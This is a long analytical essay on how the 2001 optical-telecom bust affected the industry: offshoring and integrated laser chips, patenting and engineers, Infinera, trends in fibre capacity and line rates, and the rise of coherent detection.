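Three manufacturers supplied the data on making the laser and modulator. One was highly automated, one relied on manual labour and one was in between. Fuchs and Kirchain checked these data against information from three customers and four makers of production equipment. Six companies supplied the data on assembly. The resulting "generic" factory is an average, and averaging also protected each company's secrets.

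### The cheapest plan and its side effect

The approximate costs below follow from the savings that Fuchs and Kirchain report for each choice at a volume of 30,000 devices a year.

| Place of production | Separate laser and modulator | Integrated laser and modulator |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $660 | $570 |
| Developing East Asia | $470 | $380, if US yields could be matched |

In the United States the integrated device was $92 (14%) cheaper, even though barely one in forty worked. The extra chips the factory threw away cost less than the packaging, assembly and testing it avoided. The result held across the range of yields that Fuchs and Kirchain expected in the industry.

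Moving the older, discrete design to East Asia saved $193 per device. That made it $101 cheaper than an integrated device made in the United States, and the company needed no new technology to produce it.

Even with East Asia's low wages, making the integrated device there would have saved $83 over the discrete design if a factory could have matched American yields. That is only $9 less than the saving in the United States. But production engineers told Fuchs and Kirchain that they expected the already tiny yield to drop further abroad, and that production would stop altogether without engineers nearby to deal with each crisis. The figure in the table's bottom right-hand cell was therefore hypothetical at the time.

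Moving production to Asia removed the business case for improving the integrated chip, though the project was no worse as engineering. Before the move, success would have saved the company $92 per device. Afterwards, the company would have had to make the new chip at home, for $101 more per device than it was already paying for the old one.

A company also couldn't easily keep one factory for each design. Unit costs for the integrated device fell by 15% as volume rose from 10,000 to 30,000 devices a year, but by only another 2% as it rose to 50,000, so an efficient factory needed to make about 30,000. That was the entire market for this kind of device in 2001. With several times as many orders, a company might have assembled the old design in Asia while its engineers worked on the new one at home. The bust made the choice harsher by making it urgent to cut costs and by leaving only enough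 demand for one efficient factory.

The integrated device was smaller and possibly more reliable, but telecom customers did not yet need either advantage enough to pay for it. Fuchs and Kirchain thought the biggest opportunity was in computing, where optical links between and within computers might eventually sell in billions of units a year, compared with thousands in telecoms. Companies struggling to survive until the next year could not borrow against those possible future sales.

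They also tested adding an isolator, a part that stops reflected light from returning to the laser. They assumed that building it into the chip would cost nothing, which is the most favorable assumption for integration. Even so, at 100,000 transmitters a year, a company assembling separate parts in East Asia would have lower costs if it could buy its materials there for 35% less. They asked two people from different companies, and both thought that discount was reasonable.

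### How solid is the $101?

If the American factory raised its yield on the integrated device from 2.3% to 3.3%, the device would cost less than the East Asian discrete device at every volume. Fuchs and Kirchain call this a large improvement because it means 43% more good devices from the same number of starts, and they are right that it would take time and money. But it is only one percentage point in a young process, and a company that expected to learn quickly could reasonably have kept making the integrated device in America.

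The East Asian costs for the laser and modulator are also estimates, because none of the three manufacturers made these chips there. Fuchs and Kirchain applied the differences they had seen in assembly plants to fabrication. They compared the model's equipment, floor space and staffing with those of real factories, but checked its unit costs with each company only to within an order of magnitude. The ranking of the plans is more reliable than the dollar amounts, since all the plans share most of their inputs.

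Fuchs and Kirchain published a later version of this work, *Design for Location*, in *Management Science* in 2010. Ten manufacturers in the United States and East Asia supplied data on more than 150 process steps for each design. Seven of the eight with US headquarters had chosen to move and to make the older design. The paper concludes that the older design can be cheaper under East Asian production conditions, so integration "no longer pays" once a company has moved. In the 2007 figures, integration would still have paid there at American yields. On the later finding, even a company that solved the problem of distance might have had no reason to integrate.

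Fuchs told MIT Technology Review (*Location Matters in Manufacturing*, 2011) that the companies that moved "largely abandoned" work on the integrated design. There are other possible reasons. Rubenstein (2006) reported that component makers had shelved integration because they were short of cash, and that interest in it was already reviving. The technology was also difficult. Optics & Photonics News' *A New Era in Optical Integration* attributes decades of slow progress to the variety of parts a chip must combine, the immaturity of indium phosphide manufacturing, and the wavelength of light, which limits how small the parts can get. Transistors have no such limit at that scale, so optical chips could never have shrunk as electronic ones did.

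### What the patents and inventors did

Yang, Nugent and Fuchs (2016), in *Gains from others' losses*, examined patents from 28 leading US makers of optoelectronic components for telecoms and followed the inventors as they changed employers. When companies moved production offshore, they patented less in monolithic integration but more in everything else. That looks like the change of direction the cost model would predict, since a simple shortage of cash should have reduced research of every kind.

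An earlier version of the same research complicates this. According to the National Research Council's summary of the 2011 results, companies that moved only assembly patented less in integration and more in other areas, but companies that also moved fabrication patented less across all of optoelectronics. Lack of money remains a plausible explanation for the second group's decline. Losing the factory is another, since engineers who can't try an idea on a nearby production line may have fewer ideas worth patenting.

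The comparison can't show that moving caused the change, because the companies chose whether to move. A company that had already lost faith in integration had less reason to keep an expensive factory at home, and would have patented less in integration wherever it made its products. The bust also hit all of them at about the time they were deciding. Patent counts are an uneven measure of research, because a minor variation on a known filter counts as much as a new kind of laser. A rise in "everything else" might therefore consist largely of small improvements.

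Evidence from Taiwanese electronics companies makes it more believable that moving production abroad reduces innovation. In *Does Offshoring Production Reduce Innovation*, Branstetter, Chen and colleagues studied a policy change that allowed these companies to move certain products abroad. Using the policy change avoids much of the bias that arises because companies that choose to move production may differ from those that don't. Patenting related to those products fell and stayed lower. The decline was in patents on new products, while patents on production methods showed no significant change. The study did not cover laser makers, but it found an effect in the same direction.

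Moving production can also pay for research. Gu, Lileeva and Trefler (2026), in *On the Negative Consequences of Low-Wage Offshoring for Innovation*, found that greater offshoring reduced companies' research spending by 15% between 2002 and 2011, yet the companies that offshored most innovated more. They attribute this to the rising quality of Chinese parts, which raised profits for every company that offshored but encouraged innovation only at the largest offshorers. After the bust, most optical component makers were too small and earned too little profit to count on this effect.

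Yang and colleagues found that most inventors who had worked on integrated optical chips at the offshoring companies left for employers outside the industry and stopped working on the chips, though their knowledge may have been useful to their new employers. An important minority joined a single company in the same industry that had kept its production in the United States, and that company came to dominate the technology.

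The National Research Council concluded that the United States had not lost its ability to innovate in integration, because start-ups and universities had taken over from the established component makers. That conclusion covers only the United States, though. Between 2001 and 2004, US companies and institutions filed fewer optoelectronics patents each year while those in Japan filed more, and American companies told Fuchs and Kirchain that their Japanese competitors might be well ahead in integrated designs. About a decade after production moved to Asia, *Global Trends in Optical Manufacturing* in Optics & Photonics News reported that the production base there was attracting research by both local and foreign companies.

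### Infinera

The company that hired those inventors was very probably Infinera, of Sunnyvale, California, though this is an inference. The National Research Council lists Infinera among the few US companies, mainly start-ups, that kept all their manufacturing in the country. Of the three companies it lists, only Infinera built its business on large indium phosphide chips. The other two, Kotura and Luxtera, worked in silicon photonics, which makes optical parts in silicon.

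Infinera took the most ambitious integrated optical chip of the period from first outside funding to launch entirely within the bust. Three engineers founded the company in 2000, and it raised its first outside money in April 2001, when the market was already falling. Light Reading's *Infinera Claims Breakthroughs* (2004) reports that it announced its first products on 3 May 2004. They were a set of photonic integrated circuits (the optical counterpart of electronic chips) and a transmission system that used them.

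Earlier commercial chips combined two functions, such as a laser and a modulator. Infinera combined more than 50 on a chip that could carry 100 Gb/s, according to Converge Digest's *Infinera to Present 10x40 Gbps Photonic*. Infinera's paper *The first commercial large-scale InP photonic integrated circuits* describes a transmitter with ten 10 Gb/s channels, each with its own tunable laser and modulator. A matching chip received the signals at the other end.

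A chip with ten wavelengths had different economics from a single laser and modulator because it made converting each wavelength to an electrical signal and back much cheaper. Optical amplifiers had let carriers avoid paying for that conversion. Infinera's system converted the signals deliberately, to clean them up electronically and to let carriers add or remove traffic at more places along a route.

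Infinera also sold the whole system, so it could recover the cost of its chip through sales of the surrounding equipment, which had higher margins. A company that sold only components had to offer an integrated chip for less than the separate parts. This difference probably helps explain why a start-up could afford a factory that much larger component makers had decided against, although venture capital paid for the early years.

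Infinera kept its factory close to its engineers. It bought blank indium phosphide wafers from outside suppliers and did all the processing and extensive testing in Sunnyvale, according to Light Reading's *A Peek Into Infinera's PICs*, an account of a visit to the plant.

Yield was the obvious danger. If a chip has 50 parts that fail independently, and one failure ruins the chip, then

chip yield = (yield of each part)^50

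For half the chips to work, each part has to work 98.6% of the time. If each part worked 93% of the time, fewer than 3% of the chips would work. Real faults are not independent, since a bad patch on a wafer can spoil several neighbouring parts at once, but the calculation shows why most component makers were wary of putting more than two functions on one chip.

Infinera's engineers adapted the silicon chip industry's methods for managing yield and argued in *Large-scale DWDM photonic integrated circuits* that their chips could be manufactured at scale. Infinera (2008) later claimed that the manufacturing efficiency of its chip factory had risen 60-fold since volume production began in 2004. This is weak evidence about how many chips worked, because efficiency is a broader term than yield and the gain may have started from a very low base. Still, it suggests that a company that kept its engineers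 on the problem could have improved yield by 43%.

Infinera's chips worked in the field. Infinera (2007) reported that by December 2006 they had run for a combined ten million hours in customers' networks without a failure, and by September 2008 the company claimed more than 100 million hours. These are the supplier's own counts, but carriers with failing equipment would have had good reason to dispute them. In 2006 Infinera also demonstrated a laboratory chip with 40 channels at 40 Gb/s each, or 1.6 Tb/s in total, though Rubenstein noted that it was several years from use.

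The computing market that Fuchs and Kirchain had in mind took much longer to appear. Nokia now offers monolithic indium phosphide chips for links inside AI data centres, at up to 3.2 Tb/s, according to its product page *ICE-D Intra-Data-Center optics*. A component maker that had kept its integration programme alive in 2003 to serve such customers would have needed shareholders willing to wait many years for a return.

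### What became of the engineers the boom had hired

Inventors with patents are a small and unusual part of any workforce. The best evidence on the many more people who entered technology jobs in the late 1990s comes from French pay records. In *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, Hombert and Matray (2021) found that about a third of skilled people starting work in France during the boom joined the information and communication technology sector. They started on 5% more than similar people in other sectors but were earning 6% less fifteen years later, so their pay had grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly.

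Hombert and Matray found that neither job losses in the bust nor lasting weak demand for the sector's services explained the gap, which was concentrated in scientific and technical occupations. In the newest version of the study, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026), they conclude that the workers' skills became obsolete unusually fast. They also rule out the possibility that the boom had simply attracted weaker recruits.

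These results cover software, telecoms and other fields in one country, and optical engineers may have fared differently. But they suggest that some of the expertise the optical industry lost after 2001 would have lost value even if companies had kept their staff. An engineer who had spent three years tuning the production of one 10 Gb/s laser knew a lot about a product that was about to be replaced. Knowledge of how to make several functions work on one piece of indium phosphide stayed useful for longer, as Infinera's recruits showed, but only a minority of the people who had it found an employer that wanted it.

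Hombert and Matray also found that during the boom, investors put disproportionate amounts of money into the companies whose workers' productivity would later fall the most. Some of the damage to engineers' skills therefore began while the industry was still hiring.

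## Did technical progress slow after 2001, and was the bust the cause?

Component makers cut research so deeply after 2001 that one would expect optical technology to have advanced more slowly, and one measure strongly supports this. Commercial system capacity doubled every year for about five years during the boom, according to Winzer, a Bell Labs researcher writing in *Chinese Optics Letters*. Over roughly the next decade it grew only tenfold, or about 26% a year.

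The boom is an odd baseline, though, because fibre capacity had not grown that fast before. Whether progress slowed also depends on the measure. Line rates rose at almost the same pace before and after 2001, while laboratory records grew more slowly than commercial capacity for several years.

### Commercial capacity before and after the boom

Essiambre and Tkach (2012), in *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks*, estimated that the capacity of a single fibre had grown 10,000-fold in the three decades since the first commercial systems, but only tenfold in the last of those decades. Annual rates make periods of different lengths comparable:

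annual growth = (capacity at end ÷ capacity at start)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

Tenfold growth in ten years is 26% a year. The other 1,000-fold growth must have come in the first two decades, at 41% a year, so the annual growth rate seems to have fallen by more than a third.

But the first two decades include the boom, when capacity doubled every year for five years, a 32-fold increase. In the other fifteen years, capacity grew 31-fold, which is again 26% a year. On these figures, growth sped up for five years and then returned to its earlier rate.

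The exact agreement is luck, because Essiambre and Tkach gave powers of ten and Winzer said the boom lasted "about 5 years". If capacity grew 500-fold in the first two decades, the rate outside the boom was 20% a year, and if it grew 2,000-fold, the rate was 32%. If the boom lasted six years, the rate was 22%, and if it lasted four, the rate was 29%. All of these rates are much closer to 26% than to an annual doubling, so ordinary rounding matters little.

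A larger error in the 10,000-fold figure would matter more, and there is some reason to suspect one. According to Winzer's *Optical Networking Beyond WDM*, commercial systems carried close to 10 Tb/s by 2013. A 10,000-fold gain would mean they started at about 1 Gb/s, but commercial systems in the early 1980s were slower. If the true gain was 100,000-fold, and the last decade still contributed only a factor of ten, growth outside the boom would have been 47% a year before 2001, and the fall to 26% afterwards would be a real slowdown.

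Other published figures don't settle whether progress slowed. Alferness put growth at about 100-fold every ten years for thirty years, or a millionfold in total. An article in Communications of the ACM put total growth since the 1970s at ten-million-fold. These larger figures probably include laboratory records. Nokia's *Meeting the demand for optical bandwidth over the next decade* describes growth of more than 100-fold over two decades as 40% a year. But 100-fold growth in twenty years is 26% a year, and 40% a year would be more than 800-fold.

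Comparing particular systems is safer. The 1977 and 1986 figures below are for AT&T systems in Winzer's review. The later figures are for the first commercial WDM systems, Nortel's 2000 system, and the systems on sale around 2013.

| Period | Capacity of one fibre | Multiple | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1986 | 45 Mb/s to 3.4 Gb/s | 76 | 62% |
| 1986–1995 | 3.4 to 20 Gb/s | 6 | 22% |
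| 1995–2000 | 20 to 560 Gb/s | 28 | 95% |
| 2000–2013 | 560 Gb/s to about 10 Tb/s | 18 | 25% |

Capacity grew by 95% a year during the boom, which confirms Winzer's annual doubling, and by 25% a year afterwards, which is close to the rate in the decade before the boom. But it had grown much faster than 25% a year in the first years of fibre, when engineers were replacing multi-mode fibre with single-mode fibre. Light takes many paths through multi-mode fibre, so pulses smear quickly. Over the eighteen years before the boom, capacity grew by about 40% a year. So after the boom the industry returned to the pace of the late 1980s and early 1990s, which was already slower than its early pace.

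The later growth rate also depends on which system is used as the endpoint, but it is well below the boom rate either way. In Optics & Photonics News (2015), Winzer wrote that equipment makers had begun offering systems in 2013 that could carry close to 20 Tb/s once fully equipped. Growth is 32% a year if measured to those systems, and 35% if measured to the 70 Tb/s system he lists for 2016, which needed a second band of amplifiers.

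Kim Roberts of the equipment maker Ciena dated the fast and slow periods almost the other way round. In Gazettabyte's *Optical transmission's era of rapid capacity growth*, he described 1995 to 2006 as years of gradual increase, with rapid growth starting only when 40 Gb/s systems arrived. The disagreement comes mostly from his measure, which is how many bits per second fit into each hertz of optical spectrum. Much of the boom's growth came from adding more wavelengths of the same kind to empty parts of the spectrum, which doesn't raise that figure.

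### Why the number of wavelengths stopped growing

During the boom, engineers raised both the number of wavelengths and the line rate. Nortel's systems, which presumably used 56 wavelengths at 10 Gb/s, had seven times as many wavelengths as the first commercial WDM systems and four times the line rate.

By about 2013 a typical large system had 100 wavelengths at 100 Gb/s each, according to Alferness. Since 2000 the line rate had risen tenfold, but the number of wavelengths had less than doubled.

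The amplifier had no room for more wavelengths. The EDFA typically amplifies light with wavelengths between 1,530 and 1,565 nanometres, a band about 4.4 terahertz wide. Neighbouring signals need space between them, usually 50 gigahertz, so the band fits 88. Systems with a slightly wider band fit 96.

*Research on Survivability Strategies of Virtual Network* (2020) gives the capacity of a full band of wavelengths as 0.24 Tb/s at a line rate of 2.5 Gb/s per wavelength, and 9.6 Tb/s at 100 Gb/s. The increase in line rate accounts for the whole 40-fold gain. Once the band is full, capacity can grow only as fast as the line rate, unless engineers space the signals more closely or add another band.

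### Line rates barely changed pace

Line rates rose by about 20% a year over the long run, including in the decade to 2015, according to Winzer's article in Optics & Photonics News. Later slides by Winzer, Collings and Liu (2018), in *ON2020*, give a similar growth figure of 22% a year for single-lane rates in data-centre links.

Individual products fit this trend both before and after the bust. AT&T's 1986 system sent 1.7 Gb/s on each of two wavelengths. Nortel began shipping 10 Gb/s systems in 1996 and had sold more than 1,500 by October 1998, as Galbi noted. Line rates therefore grew by 19% a year from 1986 to 1996. In 2010 equipment makers were selling 100 Gb/s systems, though carriers rarely installed them yet, according to IEEE ComSoc's *2016 OCP Summit* (2016), a report of a talk by Winzer. Line rates therefore grew by 18% a year from 1996 to 2010.

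Growth was less even than these averages suggest. At 20% a year from 10 Gb/s in 1996, the best systems would have reached about 25 Gb/s in 2001 and 62 Gb/s in 2006. But 10 Gb/s remained the standard rate for most of that decade, and 40 Gb/s was only starting to spread at the end. The industry then caught up within a few years. A delay to the next product generation caused by the bust would explain this pattern, but line rates always rise in large steps, so even a healthy industry would spend years below the trend between steps.

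Although the trend was steady, engineers also changed how they achieved it. Up to 10 Gb/s, they mainly made lasers, modulators and electronics switch faster. Most 100 Gb/s systems instead combined four slower streams on one wavelength, each running at about 25 Gb/s before the extra bits for error correction. The receiver separated them by coherent detection, which measures more than the light's brightness. Between 1996 and 2010, the speed of each stream rose only 2.5-fold, or about 7% a year, compared with 19% a year in the decade before.

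Judged by what a component maker's engineers had to build, the modulator and the detector, progress slowed sharply. The slowdown was partly a design choice, since faster streams suffer more from dispersion, and equipment makers had already sold some 40 Gb/s systems that used direct detection. A carrier buying a 100 Gb/s link had no reason to care how many streams it used.

### Laboratory records slowed the most

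Each year researchers report record transmissions in the last session of the industry's main conference. *Space Division Multiplexing in Optical Fibres* (Richardson, Fini and Nelson, 2013) plots these records and concludes that capacity per fibre had increased about tenfold every four years, or 78% a year, for forty years.

Fibre capacity can't have grown tenfold every four years on average over forty years, because that would multiply it by ten billion. Laboratory systems had reached about 100 Tb/s on ordinary fibre by 2013, so they would have had to start at 10 kb/s. The first commercial fibre systems were already thousands of times faster than that.

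Growth of tenfold every four years does not fit the years after 2001 either. The record fibre capacity was about 1 Tb/s in 1996, about 10 Tb/s in 2001 and about 25 Tb/s in 2007. It grew 58% a year from 1996 to 2001, which matches Alferness's figure of 100-fold per decade, but only 16% a year from 2001 to 2007. At tenfold every four years, the record would have been over 300 Tb/s in 2007, about three times what Richardson and colleagues themselves considered the limit for standard fibre.

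Records then rose another fourfold by 2013, or at least 26% a year, before Winzer noted in *Optical Networking Beyond WDM* that progress had again slowed noticeably. By then, physics was a good explanation for the slowdown. Any noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry data without errors, called the Shannon limit. In fibre, raising the power to overcome the noise eventually distorts the signals, so more power can increase that rate only up to a point. Experiments had come within a factor of two of that maximum.

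The Shannon limit can't explain the slow years from 2001 to 2007, because the records then were only a tenth to a quarter of that limit, which is about 100 Tb/s. But researchers who still used direct detection faced a lower ceiling. To carry 10 Tb/s in the usual amplifier band, they would have needed about 2.3 bits per second per hertz, more than commercial coherent systems achieved a decade later at 100 Gb/s. The records of 2001 therefore depended on using extra bands, and little more spectrum was left to add. Research also lost funding that year, which may have slowed progress too, since experiments on this scale need hundreds of lasers and a team to run them.

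Records are also only a rough guide to what carriers could have bought. Richardson and colleagues plotted the highest capacity at any transmission distance, so a short demonstration counts as much as a long one. Nor does a record require evidence that the system is affordable.

### Cost per bit

Carriers care more about the cost of sending a bit than about the capacity of one fibre, but the published price indexes are a poor way to tell whether the bust slowed progress.

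Byrne and Corrado (2015), in *Prices for Communications Equipment*, estimated that prices for US-made communications equipment fell by an average of 9.8% a year after 1985, after adjusting for improvements in quality. That is nearly ten percentage points a year faster than the official index. But the average covers many kinds of equipment besides fibre. According to a Federal Reserve (2015) note on the same research, prices for fibre transmission equipment fell too.

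The best series for this question is the price index for long-haul fibre equipment used in the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* figures. Until 1993 it follows an index for telephone exchange equipment. From 1993 to 1998 it relies on Doms's work in *Communications Equipment*. From 1998 on, the Federal Reserve calculates it from suppliers' revenue and the capacity they sold, comparing each vendor's product with the same product in the previous period so that a change in the mix of products isn't counted as a change in price.

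The index's method last changed in the middle of the boom, so a comparison with earlier years may reflect the method more than the market. The years from 1998 on are comparable with each other and span the bust. But the index measures prices, which were a poor guide to costs after 2001. If a supplier sells lasers at a loss to clear inventory, the price per bit falls quickly without any technical progress. A later recovery in margins would slow the fall in prices even if engineers were making good progress.

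### Did carriers have too much capacity to want more?

One explanation for the slowdown is that hardly anyone needed better systems. Tkach (2010), in *Scaling Optical Communications for the Next Decade and Beyond*, wrote that interest and investment in long-distance transmission had declined since the market collapsed, largely because WDM systems had enormous capacity. The systems that carriers installed early in the decade had capacities comparable to the traffic of the whole network, so a carrier that owned one had little use for another ten times as large.

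Spare capacity would have slowed progress even without the bust, because a carrier with plenty of money and a nearly empty fibre would still have waited to upgrade. Essiambre and Tkach estimated that network traffic grew only 100-fold in the three decades in which fibre capacity grew 10,000-fold, so the imbalance had been building for a long time. The crash made matters worse by leaving suppliers without the money to keep developing products until customers needed them.

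Tkach's view has some support from *Capacity Demand and Technology Challenges for Lightwave Systems in the Next Two Decades* (2006), which called for an urgent revival of basic research in wideband optical components, implying that it had lapsed. Researchers have an interest in asking for more research money, but this complaint was specific and fits the budgets and staff numbers that JDS Uniphase reported. The paper also predicted that physical limits would end the fast growth of fibre capacity, so it supports more than one explanation.

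Transatlantic cables show a similar pattern. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found that the cables' total bandwidth grew unusually fast from 1996 to 2001 and then stagnated for fifteen years. AI Impacts speculated that heavy investment during the boom caused both. The data come mainly from Wikipedia, and a notice on the page warns of uncorrected errors. More importantly, the figures count the cables that companies laid. They show that few buyers wanted more transatlantic capacity, which is Tkach's point, but not that engineers could no longer provide it.

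Better evidence comes from how long laboratory results took to reach the market. The laboratory record was about 1 Tb/s in 1996, and in 2000 Nortel was about to ship a system with more than half that capacity. By 2001 the record was about 10 Tb/s, but in 2009 the best commercial systems still carried less than a third of that, with over 80 wavelengths at 40 Gb/s, or a little over 3 Tb/s. Products did not match the 2001 record until about 2013.

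In 2001 the laboratories had many results that companies could have tried to develop, but for years companies mostly didn't. Physics alone can't easily explain the delay. Still, a healthy market might not have produced a 10 Tb/s system by 2006, because the 2001 experiments used several amplifier bands and a large number of lasers, and might have been too expensive in any market. Coherent systems later delivered the same capacity in one band.

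### Would the amplifiers have stopped the boom anyway?

The second explanation is that the amplifiers' bandwidth ran out. Nortel's 56 wavelengths already filled more than half of the standard band. A full band of 96 wavelengths at the same line rate would have carried 0.96 Tb/s, only 1.7 times as much. If capacity had kept doubling every year, as it did during the boom, equipment makers would have used up the remaining space in about nine months.

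They could still raise the line rate to 40 Gb/s, which would have quadrupled the capacity of a full band, and add a second band at slightly longer wavelengths, which would have roughly doubled it again. Together these would have taken capacity to nearly 8 Tb/s, enough for almost four more annual doublings. But doubling every year from 560 Gb/s would have reached 100 Tb/s, roughly the limit for standard fibre, in seven and a half years, so nobody could have kept up the boom rate past early 2008, however much money they had.

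Each of these options was harder than adding wavelengths to a half-empty band. A 40 Gb/s signal suffers much more from dispersion than a 10 Gb/s one, and a second band needs different amplifiers and lasers. Winzer noted in his review that multi-band systems cost more per bit than single-band ones. He saw their advantage as making further use of fibre already in the ground.

After 2001, carriers on many routes could get that advantage for much less. A carrier whose fibre was full could light an unused one in the same cable with ordinary equipment. It then didn't need to pay for a second amplifier band, so component makers had little reason to develop one. The limit on amplifier bandwidth and the surplus of fibre are therefore compatible explanations. Once the existing band was full, adding capacity to a fibre became expensive, and few customers would pay for it because of the surplus.

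This also helps explain why line rates kept rising at the same pace. Raising them was the only way to add capacity in a single band over existing fibre. Higher line rates were useful even to carriers with spare fibre, because the routers at each end were getting faster. Winzer reported that router capacities grew by about 40% to 60% a year, and that line rates began to limit the connections between routers around 2005.

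### Did the boom use up the easy gains?

Fibre capacity rose well above its old trend during the boom and stayed there. If it had grown at the old rate of 26% a year from 20 Gb/s in 1995, a fibre would have carried about 1.3 Tb/s in 2013. Commercial systems carried about 10 Tb/s, nearly eight times as much. If the boom had only brought forward later improvements, growth afterwards should have been slower than normal until capacity fell back to the old trend.

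A weaker version of the argument, that the boom brought forward gains that would otherwise have come later, is more convincing. WDM with optical amplifiers offered a one-time gain, because a band that can hold about 90 wavelengths can only be filled once. Without a boom, carriers might have filled it over ten or fifteen years. For most of that time, faster line rates would have added 20% a year and extra wavelengths perhaps another 20%, or 44% a year combined. The boom packed much of the gain from extra wavelengths into five years. If so, the 25% growth that followed was slower than it would have been without the boom, though no slower than growth before 1995.

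This version is hard to test because it relies on a hypothetical industry, but it explains the change in wavelengths and line rates better than the strict version does. It also implies that subtracting the boom from the trend, as in the calculation that gave 26% on both sides, understates underlying progress in the 1990s, because some of the 32-fold gains would have arrived anyway.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

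The most useful evidence would be a year-by-year list of every major supplier's commercial systems, showing each system's wavelength count and line rate. If bandwidth was the main constraint, wavelength counts should have levelled off at 80 to 100 at every supplier, including those that still had money, while line rates kept rising as before. If money was the main constraint, the financially weakest suppliers should have fallen behind on both measures, and 40 Gb/s should have arrived later than its technical problems alone would explain.

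Records of cancelled projects would be even more direct evidence. Tkach's explanation would gain support if a 40 Gb/s laser met its specification in 2001 and a manager then dropped it for lack of customers, whereas a project that engineers gave up because the signal would not travel far enough through existing fibre would suggest a physical limit. Component makers' annual reports seldom include the reason for a cancellation.

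Comparing countries would also help, because optoelectronics patenting fell in the United States after 2001 but rose in Japan. A shortage of money is unlikely to have been the main cause of the slowdown if Japanese laboratories made as little progress on transmission records as American ones, but it probably was if the Japanese records kept rising.

The evidence suggests that the bust caused only part of the slowdown. Even without it, annual doubling would have ended within a few years at most, and the number of wavelengths in a single band would have levelled off almost at once. But the bust probably delayed the better systems that laboratories had already shown to be possible. Products took longer to match the 2001 record than they had taken to match records in the boom years, which suggests the delay could have been as long as seven years. That estimate rests on two pairs of systems and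 assumes that the boom's speed was normal. The line-rate trend suggests a shorter delay, because line rates had made up most of the lost time by 2010.

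## How did coherent transmission reach the market during the lean years?

The commercial systems that matched the laboratory record of 2001 used coherent detection. The receiver measures the light's amplitude, phase and polarisation instead of only its brightness, and a silicon chip then corrects the distortion by calculation. Engineers developed these systems between about 2001 and 2010, while carriers had more fibre than they could use and suppliers were cutting research. In 2001 equipment makers had instead expected their next product to switch the light on and off four times faster, at 40 Gb/s per wavelength.

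### The 40 Gb/s systems that carriers postponed

Nortel had already sent 80 Gb/s on one wavelength over 480 kilometres at a Geneva trade show in 1999, according to Ciena's *Coherent optical turns 10* (2018). This company history is based on interviews with engineers who joined Ciena when it bought Nortel's optical business in 2010. One of them, Dino DiPerna, remembered the method as "really, really painful". Nortel's Ottawa laboratory was developing a 40 Gb/s product using the same method and had the same trouble with dispersion.

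A fourfold increase in line rate makes a signal sixteen times less tolerant of chromatic dispersion. Each pulse is a quarter as long, and because a shorter pulse covers four times the range of wavelengths, it also spreads four times as much. In standard fibre, two wavelengths one nanometre apart drift 17 picoseconds apart every kilometre, according to *Optical fiber transport systems and networks* (Joindot and Gosselin, 2008). Over 1,000 kilometres without correction, a pulse at 10 Gb/s would smear across about 14 bits, and a pulse at 40 Gb/s across nearly 220.

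Carriers normally cancelled the smearing with spools of fibre that had the opposite dispersion. According to *Will dispersion kill next-generation 40-Gbit/sec systems?* (Jungjohann, Schafer and colleagues, 2001), the correction at 40 Gb/s had to be accurate to within 1% across the whole band. Dispersion varies with wavelength, so a spool that suited the middle of the band could miss that target at the edges.

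Polarisation mode dispersion (PMD) was harder to cancel. Light travels through fibre in two perpendicular polarisations, and if the core isn't perfectly round, one arrives slightly later than the other. The delay changes with temperature and when a passing train shakes the cable, so a fixed spool of fibre can't correct it.

Jungjohann and colleagues, analysts at the investment bank CIBC World Markets, estimated that a simple 40-wavelength link would cost about $1 million if each PMD compensator cost about $18,000. One compensator per wavelength would account for $720,000 of that. Compensation equipment for 40 wavelengths could also take up six racks in buildings that were already cramped.

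Carriers had an easier way to add capacity. A carrier using 20 wavelengths at 10 Gb/s could quadruple its capacity by adding 60 more 10 Gb/s wavelengths, and component prices were falling fast. During the boom, carriers had built capacity about 18 months ahead of demand. By October 2001 they were adding it only as needed, and filling old 40-wavelength systems to 90% before ordering anything newer.

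Kim Roberts, one of the Nortel engineers, recalled that carriers stopped judging equipment on total cost per bit in 2001 because they could no longer afford the upfront cost of a new line. A 40 Gb/s system might have been cheaper per bit over five years, but after several months of argument, the team gave up its planned route to 40 Gb/s. Company histories tend to make decisions look wiser than they were, but the bank's analysts described the same behaviour by carriers at the time.

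The analysts expected few carriers to install 40 Gb/s systems before 2003. Even that was optimistic, since Joindot and Gosselin wrote in 2008 that suppliers were only then moving to 40 Gb/s. Some systems had sold earlier, helped by Cisco's decision to put a 40 Gb/s port on its core router, but suppliers used many different modulation formats to encode the data. According to *40G DWDM* (Schmidt, Malouin and colleagues, 2009), each format needed its own components, so component makers had to choose which to spend their research money on.

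### How a coherent receiver works

Chromatic dispersion delays each frequency in the signal by a predictable amount, so a receiver that measures both the amplitude and the phase of the light can reverse the delays. A photodiode alone does not record the phase because its current depends only on brightness. A coherent receiver recovers the phase by mixing the incoming light with light from a reference laser of nearly the same frequency.

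If the signal has amplitude S, the reference has amplitude R, and the two waves are out of step by an angle φ, the brightness of the mixture is

brightness = S² + R² + 2SR cos φ

Only the last term depends on the phase. To isolate it, the receiver mixes the beams so that the waves add at one photodiode and subtract at another, then takes the difference between the two currents. Ignoring losses, the difference is 4SR cos φ. A cosine is the same for φ and −φ, so the receiver makes a second measurement with the reference shifted by a quarter of a wave, which gives 4SR sin φ. It can then calculate the signal's amplitude and phase from the two readings.

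The receiver also splits the light into two perpendicular polarisations and takes both readings on each, which makes four electrical signals. Four analogue-to-digital converters turn these into numbers, normally taking about two samples per symbol (one setting of the light that the transmitter sends). The digital signal processor (DSP) then does the remaining steps by arithmetic.

The DSP can correct chromatic dispersion with a known formula. Over a length L of fibre with dispersion D, a part of the signal at frequency f from the centre has its phase shifted by

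phase shift = π × D × L × λ² × f² ÷ c

where λ is the wavelength and c is the speed of light. The DSP turns each frequency back by the same angle. To adapt the receiver to a longer route, an engineer only has to change the value of D × L, without fitting another spool of fibre.

Correcting the polarisation is less predictable. The fibre rotates and mixes the two polarisations, so each of the receiver's two channels contains some of both transmitted signals. The DSP separates the signals with four filters, which it keeps adjusting as the fibre moves or warms up. These filters also remove the delay that PMD causes. Engineers first developed this kind of processing for mobile networks and digital telephone lines, according to Optics & Photonics News.

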